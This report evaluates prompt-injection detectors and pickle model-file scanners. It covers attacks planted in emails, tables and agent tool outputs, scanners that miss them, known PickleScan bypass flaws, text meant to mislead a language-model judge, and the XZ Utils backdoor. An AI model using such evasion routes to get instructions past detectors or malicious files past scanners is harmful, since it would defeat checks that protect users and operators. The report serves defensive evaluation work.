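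Protect AI's detector kept its false-positive rate below 10% on the public prompts but missed one attack in seven. Its F1 was only 0.93, even at the threshold that gave the best F1 on separate tuning data. The ordinary test may also overstate its performance, because Shire and Kim reworded almost a third of their ordinary harmless prompts from a collection that Protect AI lists in its training data.

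deepset's detector flagged most harmless prompts in both groups, and all of those in unusual formats. Its model card offers a likely reason, since the harmless examples in its training data were questions and keyword searches. A polite instruction resembles neither. deepset advises users who find the detector "trigger-happy" to collect legitimate examples and retrain it.

Prompt Guard 2's low recall is partly due to Meta counting a prompt as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, while PIDS-Bench includes attacks that give the model a false context. Llama Guard is a general content filter that wasn't designed to detect injections, so its 42% result doesn't contradict its maker's claims.

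All these false-positive rates come from prompts chosen for their topic, and ordinary users would probably trigger fewer false alarms. The topic filter was loose, since only 129 of the 200 prompts Shire audited were about security or AI. Shire found 197 of the 200 clearly harmless, and a second annotator agreed on harmlessness in 199 cases, though both annotators belonged to the project. The benchmark covers only single messages in English.

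Content filters also block harmless prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that are common in injections. IBM's Granite filter flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. For Qwen3Guard, the rates were 0% and 3.5%. The paper presents a competing filter and reports no false alarms for it.

### What a 5% false-positive rate costs

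If a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate checks 100,000 requests, 100 of them attacks, only 1.6% of its alarms are real attacks. Raising its recall to 95% increases this precision to only about 1.9%, because the detector catches 95 attacks but still raises 4,995 false alarms. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 85 hours to review all 5,090.

Even perfect recall would raise precision only to 2.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would leave 999 false alarms and raise precision to 8.7%. At a rate of 0.1%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of all alarms would be real.

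Shire and Kim also calculated how the precision of their DeBERTa detector changes with the share of requests that are attacks, using its false-positive rate on ordinary prompts. Precision was 89.3% with one attack in ten requests, but 7.0% with one in a thousand. They call one in a thousand realistic, though they did not measure live traffic. An organisation that knows roughly how often it is attacked can repeat the calculation with its own rate.

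False positives are a bigger problem for AI agents, because a detector may check every piece of text that a tool returns. If a task involves four such checks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar attacks

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, June 2026) examines detectors' confidence scores when they miss an attack. It covers Protect AI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a public dataset from deepset and kept it for every other test. Two of the tests used instructions planted in emails and tables. Some of these instructions added a scam or misinformation, while others changed how the model answered, for example by making it reply in another language.

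| Test | Protect AI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Planted scams and misinformation missed | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Planted changes to the answer missed | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmless NotInject prompts flagged | 46% | 19% | 13% |

The detectors did well on jailbreaks, but Protect AI lists this jailbreak dataset among its training data, so its 14% doesn't measure how it handles unfamiliar attacks. Planted instructions were much harder to detect. Protect AI's detector also flagged 40% of the harmless emails and tables. When Biswas raised its threshold until it flagged only 1% of them, it missed at least 98% of the planted attacks.

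Biswas measures confidence by subtracting the score of each missed attack from 1 and taking the average. The result was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure. The low thresholds make this less striking than it sounds. They ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, and an attack that scores below 0.004 must have a confidence above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and gives the more informative average scores of the missed attacks, which were about 0.001 to 0.007, well under the thresholds in most tests. An application that sent only texts with middling scores for human review would therefore miss these attacks.

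Average calibration error, a common measure of how well scores match real frequencies, can hide this problem. In a test with planted scams and misinformation, where 60 of the 838 documents contained an attack, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an average error of 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone. A detector that gave every document a score of zero would have had an overall error of only 0.07, because so few of the documents contained attacks.

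### Mozilla.ai's test and the winner's training data

Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by Mozilla, tested open guardrails on two tasks that matter for agents. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, published in November 2025, it ran ten detectors on 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables containing planted instructions from BIPIA, a public benchmark, and on 11,248 harmless prompts from another dataset.

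PIGuard was the only detector that did well on both emails and tables, with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.91. Sentinel scored 0.87 on emails but 0.03 on tables, and Protect AI v2 scored 0.63 and 0.07. The deepset detector caught nearly every attack and scored 0.78 and 0.87, but its scores are less impressive than they look because a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.67 on emails and 0.80 on tables.

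PIGuard's published precision and recall imply that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Those prompts were requests to a chatbot rather than emails or tables, so a detector that treated every email as an attack could still have scored well.

The other task was to judge whether an agent had called the right function with the right details. Mozilla.ai tested two general-purpose judge models on 13,054 examples. GLIDER reached an F1 of 0.38. FlowJudge reached 0.09, which rose to 0.5 when it was given three worked examples. Repeated runs of FlowJudge on the same data agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 to 0.27. In one case, its output stated that a call met all three requirements but still marked the call as failing.

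Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, looked into PIGuard's success and found 1,116 BIPIA examples in its published training data. None of the attacks that BIPIA reserves for testing was among them, so PIGuard had not memorised those attacks. But it had been trained on the same kinds of emails and tables as the test uses, with attacks in the same style.

Liu, at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, then tested fifteen detectors on the text that tools return to agents, using two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu replayed the correct tool calls to produce outputs that were certain to be harmless, and replayed them with planted attacks to produce the malicious ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, 52.7% in τ-bench and 2.1% in AgentDojo. The detectors' ranking on BIPIA did not predict their ranking on AgentDojo.

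At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, including a message that read "Password updated." An agent that stopped at every alarm would have failed 59.8% of its tasks with PIGuard and 69.1% with Protect AI v2. The best detector in both environments, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% and 100% of the attacks with almost no false alarms. Liu found no overlap between the tests and the agent-related datasets used to train the Horizon-Labs detector, but those datasets contained similar tool outputs. The same detector caught only 37.7% of the attacks in BIPIA.

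Content filters can show a similar drop on new material. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filters on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while a version of IBM's Granite Guardian had the smallest drop, 6.5 points. Young suspects that the filters had been trained on the public prompts. The new prompts were also subtler and different in kind, so some of the drop may reflect their difficulty.

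Mozilla.ai has since made such comparisons stricter. Its *Benchmarks & Model Cards* allows two scores to be compared only if they share the same data version, labels, measure, threshold rule and testing software, and it requires a warning on any detector trained on the test data. Its *Prompt Guard 2* page lists an F1 of 0.24 for Meta's detector on deepset's dataset, but 97% recall on Gandalf, another public set of attacks.

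Together, these tests show how well Meta's 97.5% figure holds for other kinds of text. All figures below are for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model.

| Test | Tester | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private jailbreak set | Meta | 97.5% | 1% |
| Public jailbreak set | Biswas | 99.0% | 16.6% |
| Gandalf attacks | Mozilla.ai | 97.3% | no harmless prompts |
| AgentDojo tool outputs | Liu | 69.4% | 1% |
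| τ-bench tool outputs | Liu | 57.9% | 1% |
| deepset's direct injections | Biswas | 46.8% | 1% |
| PIDS-Bench, ordinary test | Shire and Kim | 36.9% | under 1%, calculated from F1 and recall |
| BIPIA emails, tables and code | Liu | 10.4% | 1% |

Meta's recall figure holds for jailbreaks, which is what Meta tested, although Biswas's threshold produced many more false alarms. The figure does not hold for instructions planted in documents, so it is of little use to someone who wants to protect an agent that reads email.

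### One layer among several

Makers reply that a guardrail is not supposed to stop everything. Meta describes Prompt Guard as an "additional layer of defense" that complements a model's safety training and other filters, and Mozilla.ai calls guardrails only one part of what a safe agent needs. This is reasonable, but whether an extra layer helps depends on which attacks it misses. Suppose 40% of attacks work on a model and a detector misses half of all attacks. If the misses are unrelated to which attacks work, 20% of attacks will succeed. If the detector misses all the ones that work, 40% will succeed, the same as without it.

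Biswas's study offers some support for the makers' claims. Without a detector, 41% of 210 planted instructions worked on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. With Protect AI's detector in front of the model, 26% would have got through and worked, compared with 25% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 40% for the smaller one. Biswas criticises the detectors because the attacks they missed worked about as often as those they caught, but for a layered defence that is better than missing mainly the attacks that work. The two more effective detectors also flagged 40% and 15% of harmless documents. The model had no other protection, so the experiment does not measure how much a detector would add to a system that already has several defences.

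Meta's published test in AgentDojo measured both how many attacks a detector prevented and how much it reduced the agent's usefulness. The larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks at a setting that reduced usefulness by 3%, compared with 22.2% for Protect AI's detector and 13.5% for deepset's. Prompt Guard 2 also scored far higher than Protect AI v2 in Liu's separate AgentDojo test, by 69.4% to 0.5%. This agreement makes Meta's AgentDojo comparison more credible than the company's private benchmark, though neither AgentDojo test used an organisation's real traffic.

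Fixed test sets overstate how well a detector protects against attackers who adapt to it. Outsiders could provide stronger evidence for the makers' reply by testing a complete system and its usual defences, with and without the detector, against attackers free to adapt. They would need to report how many attacks succeeded and how many legitimate tasks failed in each test. A detector that stopped attacks the other defences missed, without causing more failed tasks than users could accept, would be worth having even if its recall were far below the figure on its model card.

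## Do model-file scanners catch malicious models?

In a comparison published in October 2026, three open model-file scanners caught more than 90% of the malicious files they could read. But all three failed to read some malicious files, and two flagged large numbers of harmless ones. A scanner's job looks easier than a guardrail's because it reads instructions with exact meanings, while a guardrail has to judge language, where the same words can be an attack or an innocent question.

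### How loading a file can run code

Python carries out the instructions in a pickle file one at a time. One instruction imports a function by name, others supply data such as text, and another calls the function with that data. Hugging Face's guide *Pickle Scanning* explains that the file cannot contain a new function, but it can run code by passing it as text to a built-in function such as `exec`. In the guide's demonstration, a file that should hold only a message for a friend prints "you've been pwned !" before delivering the message. An attacker could make a file steal passwords instead, and the model could still load as expected.

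Harmless models use the same instructions as malicious ones. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) gives the example of a popular library that routinely saves training settings in a pickle file. The file calls `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name and is also useful to attackers. A scanner that rejected every file containing a function call would reject many ordinary models.

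Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF avoid the danger by storing only data in a fixed layout, with no instructions that could import or call anything. But Safetensors holds only a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so users need to get the code that defines the model's structure separately. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, still loads pickle files, but by default only if the functions in them are on a permitted list. Ohayon and colleagues report that this stops 15% of files on Hugging Face from loading, and users can switch the protection off.

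Other alternatives to pickle are less strict than Safetensors. Keras models, for example, can contain code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports how the scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploads handled malicious files in Keras and another format. Scanners from JFrog and Protect AI flagged some of the files. PickleScan labelled every file "not a pickle", although at least one was a pickle, and the antivirus program ClamAV flagged none.

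Pickle is still common enough to matter. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. These repositories held 9,544 pickle files, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month. Chhabria, in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, cites a much higher figure from a 2025 conference paper, roughly 45% of popular models. The figures may differ because Qin and colleagues looked only at new repositories.

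### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Most scanners extract the names of the functions a file imports and look them up in a list, without working out what the file would do. ModelScan, made by Protect AI, mainly uses a list of forbidden functions. Fickling, made by Trail of Bits, uses a list of permitted ones. PickleScan uses both, and labels a function that appears on neither list "suspicious".

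A scanner that uses a forbidden list misses anything not on it, so this method is prone to false negatives. An attacker needs only one unlisted function that can run code, and could find it in Python's large standard library or in the thousands of other packages that users install. Trail of Bits considers a complete forbidden list impossible in practice.

A permitted list blocks anything nobody has approved, so it is prone to false positives when harmless models use unusual libraries. A user whose model is blocked can report the mistake the same day, whereas a missed attack may go unnoticed until it does damage or a researcher finds the gap.

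A forbidden list that includes `getattr` also flags harmless files that use it, because the scanner checks only the name and not how it is used. A permitted list can miss an attack if one of its entries can do more than the people who wrote the list realised. According to Chhabria, Fickling treated Python's entire standard library as likely to be safe before version 0.1.8, although parts of it can open network connections.

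Companies tend to favour the method they sell or maintain. JFrog argues in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) that strict permitted lists delay work and encourage developers to switch off the check. It recommends a forbidden list kept up to date by a research team, which it offers its customers. Trail of Bits built a permitted list for machine learning from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. With this list, Fickling caught 100% of malicious files and passed 99% of safe ones in the company's own test. Trail of Bits made the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones. It does not state whether the clean files were separate from the 3,000 it had used to write the list.

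### Three scanners and 1,051 files

Qin and colleagues tested the three scanners on PickleBench, their own collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. They also tested DITTO, a scanner they built. The error rates below count only the files each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files scanned | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 |
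| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 |

The results were mostly what one would expect from the tools' lists. ModelScan's forbidden list missed the most attacks, and Fickling's permitted list raised the most false alarms. Flagging every file would have given an F1 of 0.161, slightly better than Fickling's. But the test used Fickling's default list, which permits only a few basic functions, rather than its machine-learning list, which Trail of Bits reports passes 99% of safe files. Anyone who installs Fickling would benefit from knowing which list it uses.

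PickleScan's false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless files are tested. In one part of the study, it flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%). Hugging Face had no scan result for 685 of these files and had labelled the other 21 unsafe. In *ShadowPickle*, a paper mainly about new ways to evade scanners, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) ran the tools on 3,000 popular models that they took to be harmless. PickleScan flagged none of them, but the researchers had already excluded any model flagged by Hugging Face's scanners, which include PickleScan. Neither figure shows how often PickleScan would flag an ordinary download. Fickling did badly in both studies, flagging 2,834 of the 3,000 popular models (94.5%).

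The number of files a user stops with Hugging Face's labels depends heavily on which labels they block. Among the 8,859 files with a scan result in Qin and colleagues' survey, 66% were labelled "safe", 34% "caution" and 0.2% "unsafe". Blocking only "unsafe" files would have stopped 21, all of which the researchers inspected and judged harmless. Blocking "caution" files as well would have stopped 3,019, and nobody has checked how many of those were malicious.

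Other comparisons had similar results. Ohayon and colleagues tested ModelScan, Fickling and two antivirus services on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious, and found F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.63. They also estimate that about 98% of the files that Hugging Face labels unsafe are harmless. Like Qin and colleagues, they were presenting their own scanner, which scored 0.90. *Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026) compared existing tools without proposing a new one. Some flagged too many harmless models and others missed attacks in particular file formats, so Nice concludes that a company should not rely on a single scanner when deciding which models to accept.

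DITTO does better because it checks how a file uses a function. It has the machine-learning library open the file as usual but intercepts the pickle instructions before they run. It then works through them, recording risky imports and calls without executing them, and a language model judges whether the record looks like normal loading. As a result, DITTO passed image-recognition models that use `getattr` to fetch one of their own parts. The other three scanners had flagged these models.

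The benchmark probably favours DITTO, which scored an F1 of 0.966 against 0.776 for the best existing scanner, because the same researchers built both the tool and the benchmark. Nine of the 92 malicious files were examples they had created to expose weaknesses in other scanners. Most of the harmless files were the 706 that Hugging Face had not scanned or had labelled unsafe. The rest of the benchmark came from an earlier one by other researchers, which makes the result more credible than if DITTO's developers had supplied every file.

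Like red-teaming scanners, DITTO is only as accurate as the language model it uses as an evaluator. When Qin and colleagues replaced the default model with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The default model produced 20 false alarms over three runs. In 7 of them, the verdict was "likely malicious" even though the model's written reasoning identified nothing harmful. An attacker can also put text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues describe one such attempt, which DITTO caught, but accept that more sophisticated ones might work.

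Malicious files are much rarer on Hugging Face than in PickleBench, where they make up 9% of files. If one file in a thousand were malicious, DITTO's 0.7% false-positive rate would produce about seven false alarms for each malicious file, and PickleScan's 28.7% rate would produce about 287.

### A failed scan is not a pass

ModelScan could not read a fifth of the files in PickleBench, and its error rates exclude them. In practice, someone has to decide how to handle such files, and the published rates allow a rough estimate of the effect of each choice.

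| Scanner | Malicious files let through if failed scans count as safe | Harmless files stopped if failed scans are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 of 92 (17%) | 246 of 959 (26%) |
| PickleScan | 8 of 92 (9%) | 282 of 959 (29%) |
| Fickling | 10 of 92 (11%) | 954 of 959 (over 99%) |

Counting failed scans as safe raises PickleScan's false-negative rate from 0% to 9%. Blocking the files instead raises ModelScan's false-positive rate from 4.9% to 26%, close to PickleScan's.

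Blocking a model whose scan fails is safer than allowing it, because an attacker can make the scan fail on purpose. The scanner and PyTorch use different code to open a file, and PyTorch can load some damaged or unusually packaged files that the scanner cannot read. Such a file is therefore more suspicious than an average file. JFrog advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails, whatever the reason.

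The absence of a warning can also be misleading. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* guide, a file with no badge may be waiting for a scan or may have caused an error. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found, 685, or 7%, had no valid scan result. One of these, from IBM, had 2.6 million downloads a month. The researchers found nothing malicious in the 685 files, but users could not have known that from the absence of a warning.

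Some newer tools handle failures more carefully. For example, a small pickle scanner from the company Promptfoo lowers its verdict after a timeout or a reading error instead of reporting the file as clean, according to PyPI's *Standalone pickle security scanner extracted from ModelAudit*.

### Who checks PickleScan?

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files with PickleScan, which has one listed maintainer, so a mistake in the tool can affect a very large number of users. Hugging Face warns that its scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that it keeps its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. Security companies have done much of the published checking, and several of them sell scanners or related products.

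In January 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that PickleScan had not flagged, probably because of how their creators had compressed them. The compression also prevented PyTorch's default function from loading them. ReversingLabs reported the problem on 20 January and the models were soon removed, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*.

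Another security company, Sonatype, found four flaws in PickleScan itself. Its *Bypassing picklescan* describes a gap in the forbidden list, a reliance on file extensions, and two kinds of altered archive that PyTorch could open but PickleScan could not handle. Two of the flaws became public on 26 February and 3 March 2025, with fixes in versions 0.0.21 and 0.0.22, according to AKAOMA's *mmaitre314 CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*. Version 0.0.23 contained fixes for all four. Sonatype thanks the maintainer for acting promptly but does not say when it reported the flaws, so its account does not show how long users were exposed after the maintainer learned of them.

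JFrog reported three more flaws in PickleScan on 29 June 2025, and the maintainer fixed them 65 days later, on 2 September, in version 0.0.31. All three resembled flaws that Sonatype had found. The maintainer had fixed those earlier cases, but similar weaknesses remained elsewhere in the code. PickleScan relied too much on a file's extension, failed on a damaged archive that PyTorch would accept, and did not recognise some dangerous functions because it compared names too literally.

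JFrog published its article on 2 December, three months after the fix, and called the flaws "zero-day" in the title. The term usually means no fix is available yet. Anyone who had installed version 0.0.31 was already protected against all three flaws.

Using two scanners would not always have helped. GitLab's August 2025 advisory, *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr*, describes a flaw in reading pickle files that affected PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanners. Sonatype sensibly recommends using several scanners, but they help less if they make the same assumptions about how to read a file.

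People without a rival product have also found flaws. The vulnerability database OSV (2025) credits one from December 2025 to researchers including a member of a laboratory at Tsinghua University. By September 2026, PickleScan had 58 published vulnerability records, according to *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities*. None was on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, though exploit code was public for 54 of them.

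Each dangerous function missing from PickleScan's list can become a separate record, and its wide use gives researchers a reason to look for gaps. A newer scanner with no records may have had less attention, so the 58 records don't establish that PickleScan is the worst scanner. But a version of PickleScan from a year ago is a poor defence, since anyone can use the records to look up what it misses.

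### ModelAudit and "zero false positives"

Promptfoo, which has since changed owners, released its scanner ModelAudit as open source in March 2026. Chhabria, an engineer who helped build it, writes that the team tested it on "thousands of real models with zero false positives", but the details in the same article support a weaker claim. The team scanned more than 1,000 models in 14 formats over several rounds, fixing the false positives it found in each round. The figure of zero comes from the last run, on 100 models. The team later added 12 more format scanners and tested over 200 further models, again with no false positives.

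A scanner that wrongly flags 3% of harmless models would still scan 100 of them without a false alarm about one time in twenty. The result is even weaker evidence if the 100 included models that prompted the earlier fixes, because then it mainly shows that the fixes worked. The later 200 models are better evidence if the team had not seen them before, but ModelAudit now covers more than 42 formats, so the average is about five models per format.

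According to its PyPI page, ModelAudit automatically lowers the severity of findings for more than 7,440 trusted models, chosen because they are popular or come from verified organisations. This will reduce false alarms, but it also makes a test on popular models easier to pass. Chhabria does not state whether the feature was active during the tests. The feature also carries some risk, since Ohayon and colleagues warn that attackers could use stolen access keys to upload files under a trusted company's name.

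Promptfoo's definition of a correct alarm is also a problem. Chhabria presents four models as "true positives" that most or all of the scanners on Hugging Face had missed. One has "bypass-poc" in its name, which suggests that somebody made it to demonstrate an attack. The other three look like ordinary models, one for recognising digits and two for generating text. ModelAudit flagged them because they use risky loading instructions, but Chhabria shows no harmful code in any of them. Qin and colleagues would count such a model as harmless, and the alarm as a false positive, unless the instructions did something beyond loading the model. If Promptfoo counts every risky instruction as a real finding, it can report zero false positives while flagging many harmless models.

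The evidence that ModelAudit beats ModelScan also comes from ModelAudit's maker, Promptfoo. In *ModelAudit vs ModelScan*, Promptfoo co-founder Webster used 11 test files. Chhabria reports that ModelAudit found 16 issues in them and ModelScan found 3. One file can contain several issues, so these totals do not show how many malicious files each tool caught. Three of the files were configuration files, which ModelScan does not cover, according to Promptfoo's table of formats. Webster made the test setup public, so others can repeat the comparison.

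None of the comparisons by Qin, Pradhan, Ohayon and Nice included ModelAudit. Its broad coverage could help a company that receives models in many formats, but how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms is still unknown.

### What a competitor's finding is worth

While building ModelAudit, Promptfoo's engineers found seven flaws in other scanners, four in Fickling and three in PickleScan. One of the PickleScan flaws, published on 3 March 2026 with the maximum severity score of 10, let attackers bypass its entire forbidden list. Chhabria reports that the maintainers of both tools fixed the problems quickly. Promptfoo had a commercial reason to find and publicise these flaws, but other people can check them by testing whether the old version misses a given file and the new one catches it.

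Commercial interest is more likely to affect how a company describes a flaw. JFrog rated all three of its findings 9.3 out of 10 for severity. In one of them, PickleScan still flagged the malicious function, but only as "suspicious" instead of "dangerous", so a user who blocked suspicious files would have been safe. The article also recommends JFrog's products. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page shows that JFrog supplies one of the other scanners on the site, so JFrog benefits if readers lose faith in PickleScan.

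Companies also choose which tools to examine. PickleScan's code and lists are public, which makes gaps easier to find, while JFrog's scanner is proprietary. Finding many flaws in PickleScan therefore does not show that JFrog's scanner has fewer. A researcher at Checkmarx, another security company, found that attackers can easily get past blocklists, and that allowlists are too rigid for the variety of models people share.

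A competitor's report is a good reason to update PickleScan, but much weaker evidence for replacing it with the competitor's product. Justifying the replacement would require testing both tools on the same malicious and harmless files and counting the scans that failed.

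## Who checks the code when maintainers are few?

Rival companies had commercial reasons to read PickleScan's code closely, and they found many of its flaws. Tools without such rivals depend on a few maintainers and on strangers who choose to read the code. A study of 133 popular open-source projects found that about two-thirds relied on one or two developers for knowledge of most of their code. An audit of 25 popular AI projects found none that reviewed every change. AI can now find flaws in such code faster than the maintainers can check and fix them.

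### The claim that many readers make code safe

In the 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond summed up the case for open code as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he called Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. *Increased security through open source* (2008) supports this view by arguing that users can inspect the code themselves or hire someone they trust to do it, that different users are likely to find different bugs, and that anyone who finds a bug can also fix it. The paper also cites evidence that patches came out almost twice as fast for open-source software as for closed software.

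The argument depends on readers checking the code in different ways. Suppose each reader has a 5% chance of spotting a particular flaw. If 20 people read the code independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If all 20 look in the same places for the same things, the chance stays close to 5%. The chance is zero if nobody reads the code, even when the licence allows anyone to.

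Studies of Linus's Law have reached different conclusions. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) cites one that found files changed by at least nine developers were sixteen times more likely to contain a vulnerability. This is weaker evidence against the law than it seems, because the study counted people who changed a file, and someone who changes ten lines may never read the rest. Files that many people change also tend to be large and important, so they have more room for flaws and researchers have more reason to look for them. Still, having many contributors doesn't guarantee that code is safe.

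*The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric* (2020) offers some support for the law. It measures the share of a project's changes that fix bugs. Projects run by large communities had 219 authors on average, more than twice as many as the others. Their share of fixes was 0.26, 21% above the average for all projects. The paper attributes this to large communities finding bugs more efficiently, but it could also mean that their projects had more bugs to fix. The measure cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

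### How many maintainers are unpaid or alone?

More than 400 maintainers answered a survey in mid-2024, according to Tidelift's *Paid maintainers do more maintenance and documentation work than unpaid maintainers*. Asked to pick one description of themselves, 60% chose "unpaid hobbyist". On another question, which let them select several sources of income, only 47% said they were not paid for maintaining projects. Some self-described hobbyists evidently get a little money for the work. Tidelift's business was paying maintainers on behalf of companies, so its sample may include more paid maintainers than usual.

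In a survey described in Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. The share who complained that the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile rose from 32% in the previous survey to 38%.

Figures on maintainers who work alone are harder to find. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, collected 1,135 projects with links to ChatGPT conversations in their code, and the median project had one contributor. Most of these projects were small, and probably few other people depended on them. For popular projects, the number of contributors can overstate how many people maintain the code, because a person who once corrected a spelling mistake counts as much as the person who wrote the program.

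### Working out a truck factor

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without anyone who knows most of its code. The name comes from imagining that a truck hits them. People worried about this long before the term existed. In 1994, a contributor to Python's mailing list reported that people at a meeting had objected to using the language because it depended on one person, its creator Guido van Rossum.

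Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate the number from a project's change history. They first score how well each developer knows each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × created + 0.164 × own changes − 0.321 × ln(1 + others' changes)

"Created" is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for everyone else. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

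The table shows an invented history of a small scanner with four files and three developers, Asha, Bruno and Carla. The changes don't include each file's creation.

| File | Created by | Later changes (Asha, Bruno, Carla) | Scores (Asha, Bruno, Carla) | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Asha | 6, 1, 0 | 5.15, 2.83, none | Asha |
| Detectors | Asha | 3, 9, 1 | 4.11, 4.25, 2.63 | Asha and Bruno |
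| Report | Asha | 2, 0, 0 | 4.72, none, none | Asha |
| Loader | Bruno | 0, 4, 2 | none, 4.69, 3.10 | Bruno |

Bruno has changed the detectors file often enough to count as an author, though he did not create it. Carla has worked on two files but does not count as an author of either.

The method then removes the author with the most files and repeats this until fewer than half of the files have an author left. It first removes Asha, who has three files. Bruno still covers two of the four files, which is exactly half, so the method continues. Removing Bruno leaves no file with an author, so the truck factor is 2. If Asha had written one more file alone, removing Asha would have left authors for only two of five files, and the truck factor would have been 1.

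This method gave 65% of the 133 popular projects a truck factor of 2 or less. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers about the results, the developers agreed at least partly in 84% of the valid answers that the method had identified the main authors, but only 53% of the answers were at least partly positive about the truck factor.

The result also depends on which files are included and which formula is used. Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included thousands of short installation recipes, most of which other people could do without. When they left the recipes out, it was 2. The next table compares the original tool's results, as listed by Ecosyste.ms, with those of Cury and Avelino, whose formula also considers lines added, file size and the time since a developer last touched the file.

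| Project | Original tool, November 2016 | Cury and Avelino, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vue | 1 | 2 |
| React | 4 | 6 |
| Electron | 1 | 16 |
| TensorFlow | 2 | 149 |
| Rails | 11 | 455 |

Some of these projects have grown, but growth alone is unlikely to explain Rails's increase from 11 to 455. Anyone comparing two projects should use the same tool on both, at about the same date.

There seems to be no published truck factor for garak, PickleScan, Guardrails AI or any of the other security tools discussed so far. The closest figure is for AutoGPT, a popular AI agent, which had a truck factor of 6 in Cury and Avelino's study. Trendshift counts 99 contributors to garak, but we can't tell from that count how many of them understand its core. A user could calculate garak's truck factor from its public history, ideally both with and without the probes, because probes, like Homebrew's recipes, are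 separate pieces that an outsider can write without knowing the rest of the program.

AI-written code may make these estimates too optimistic, because a developer who pastes in code from a chatbot gets credit for knowing it. Cury and Avelino found that, on average, developers had copied 39% of the code in the ChatGPT conversations they linked to. They then simulated developers copying that share of their additions to some files in 24 well-known projects, and gave them no credit for the copied lines. Of 120 recalculated truck factors, 86 fell, typically by two people, and one rose. AutoGPT's stayed at 6. The simulation is probably too harsh in assuming that developers learn nothing from code they copy, but the copying it models dates from before coding agents wrote whole features.

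### How XZ Utils gained a second maintainer

Adding a maintainer raises the truck factor, but it doesn't protect a project if the new maintainer is an attacker. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone. From late 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent in useful changes. In 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over some control. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited his work, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Jia Tan became a maintainer and began publishing releases.

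Two releases of XZ Utils in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it let anyone with a certain secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote machine. The attacker hid most of the malicious code in test files and put the script that activated it in the release archive but not in the public repository.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer outside the project, was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published the discovery on 29 March, before the bad versions had reached most stable releases of Linux.

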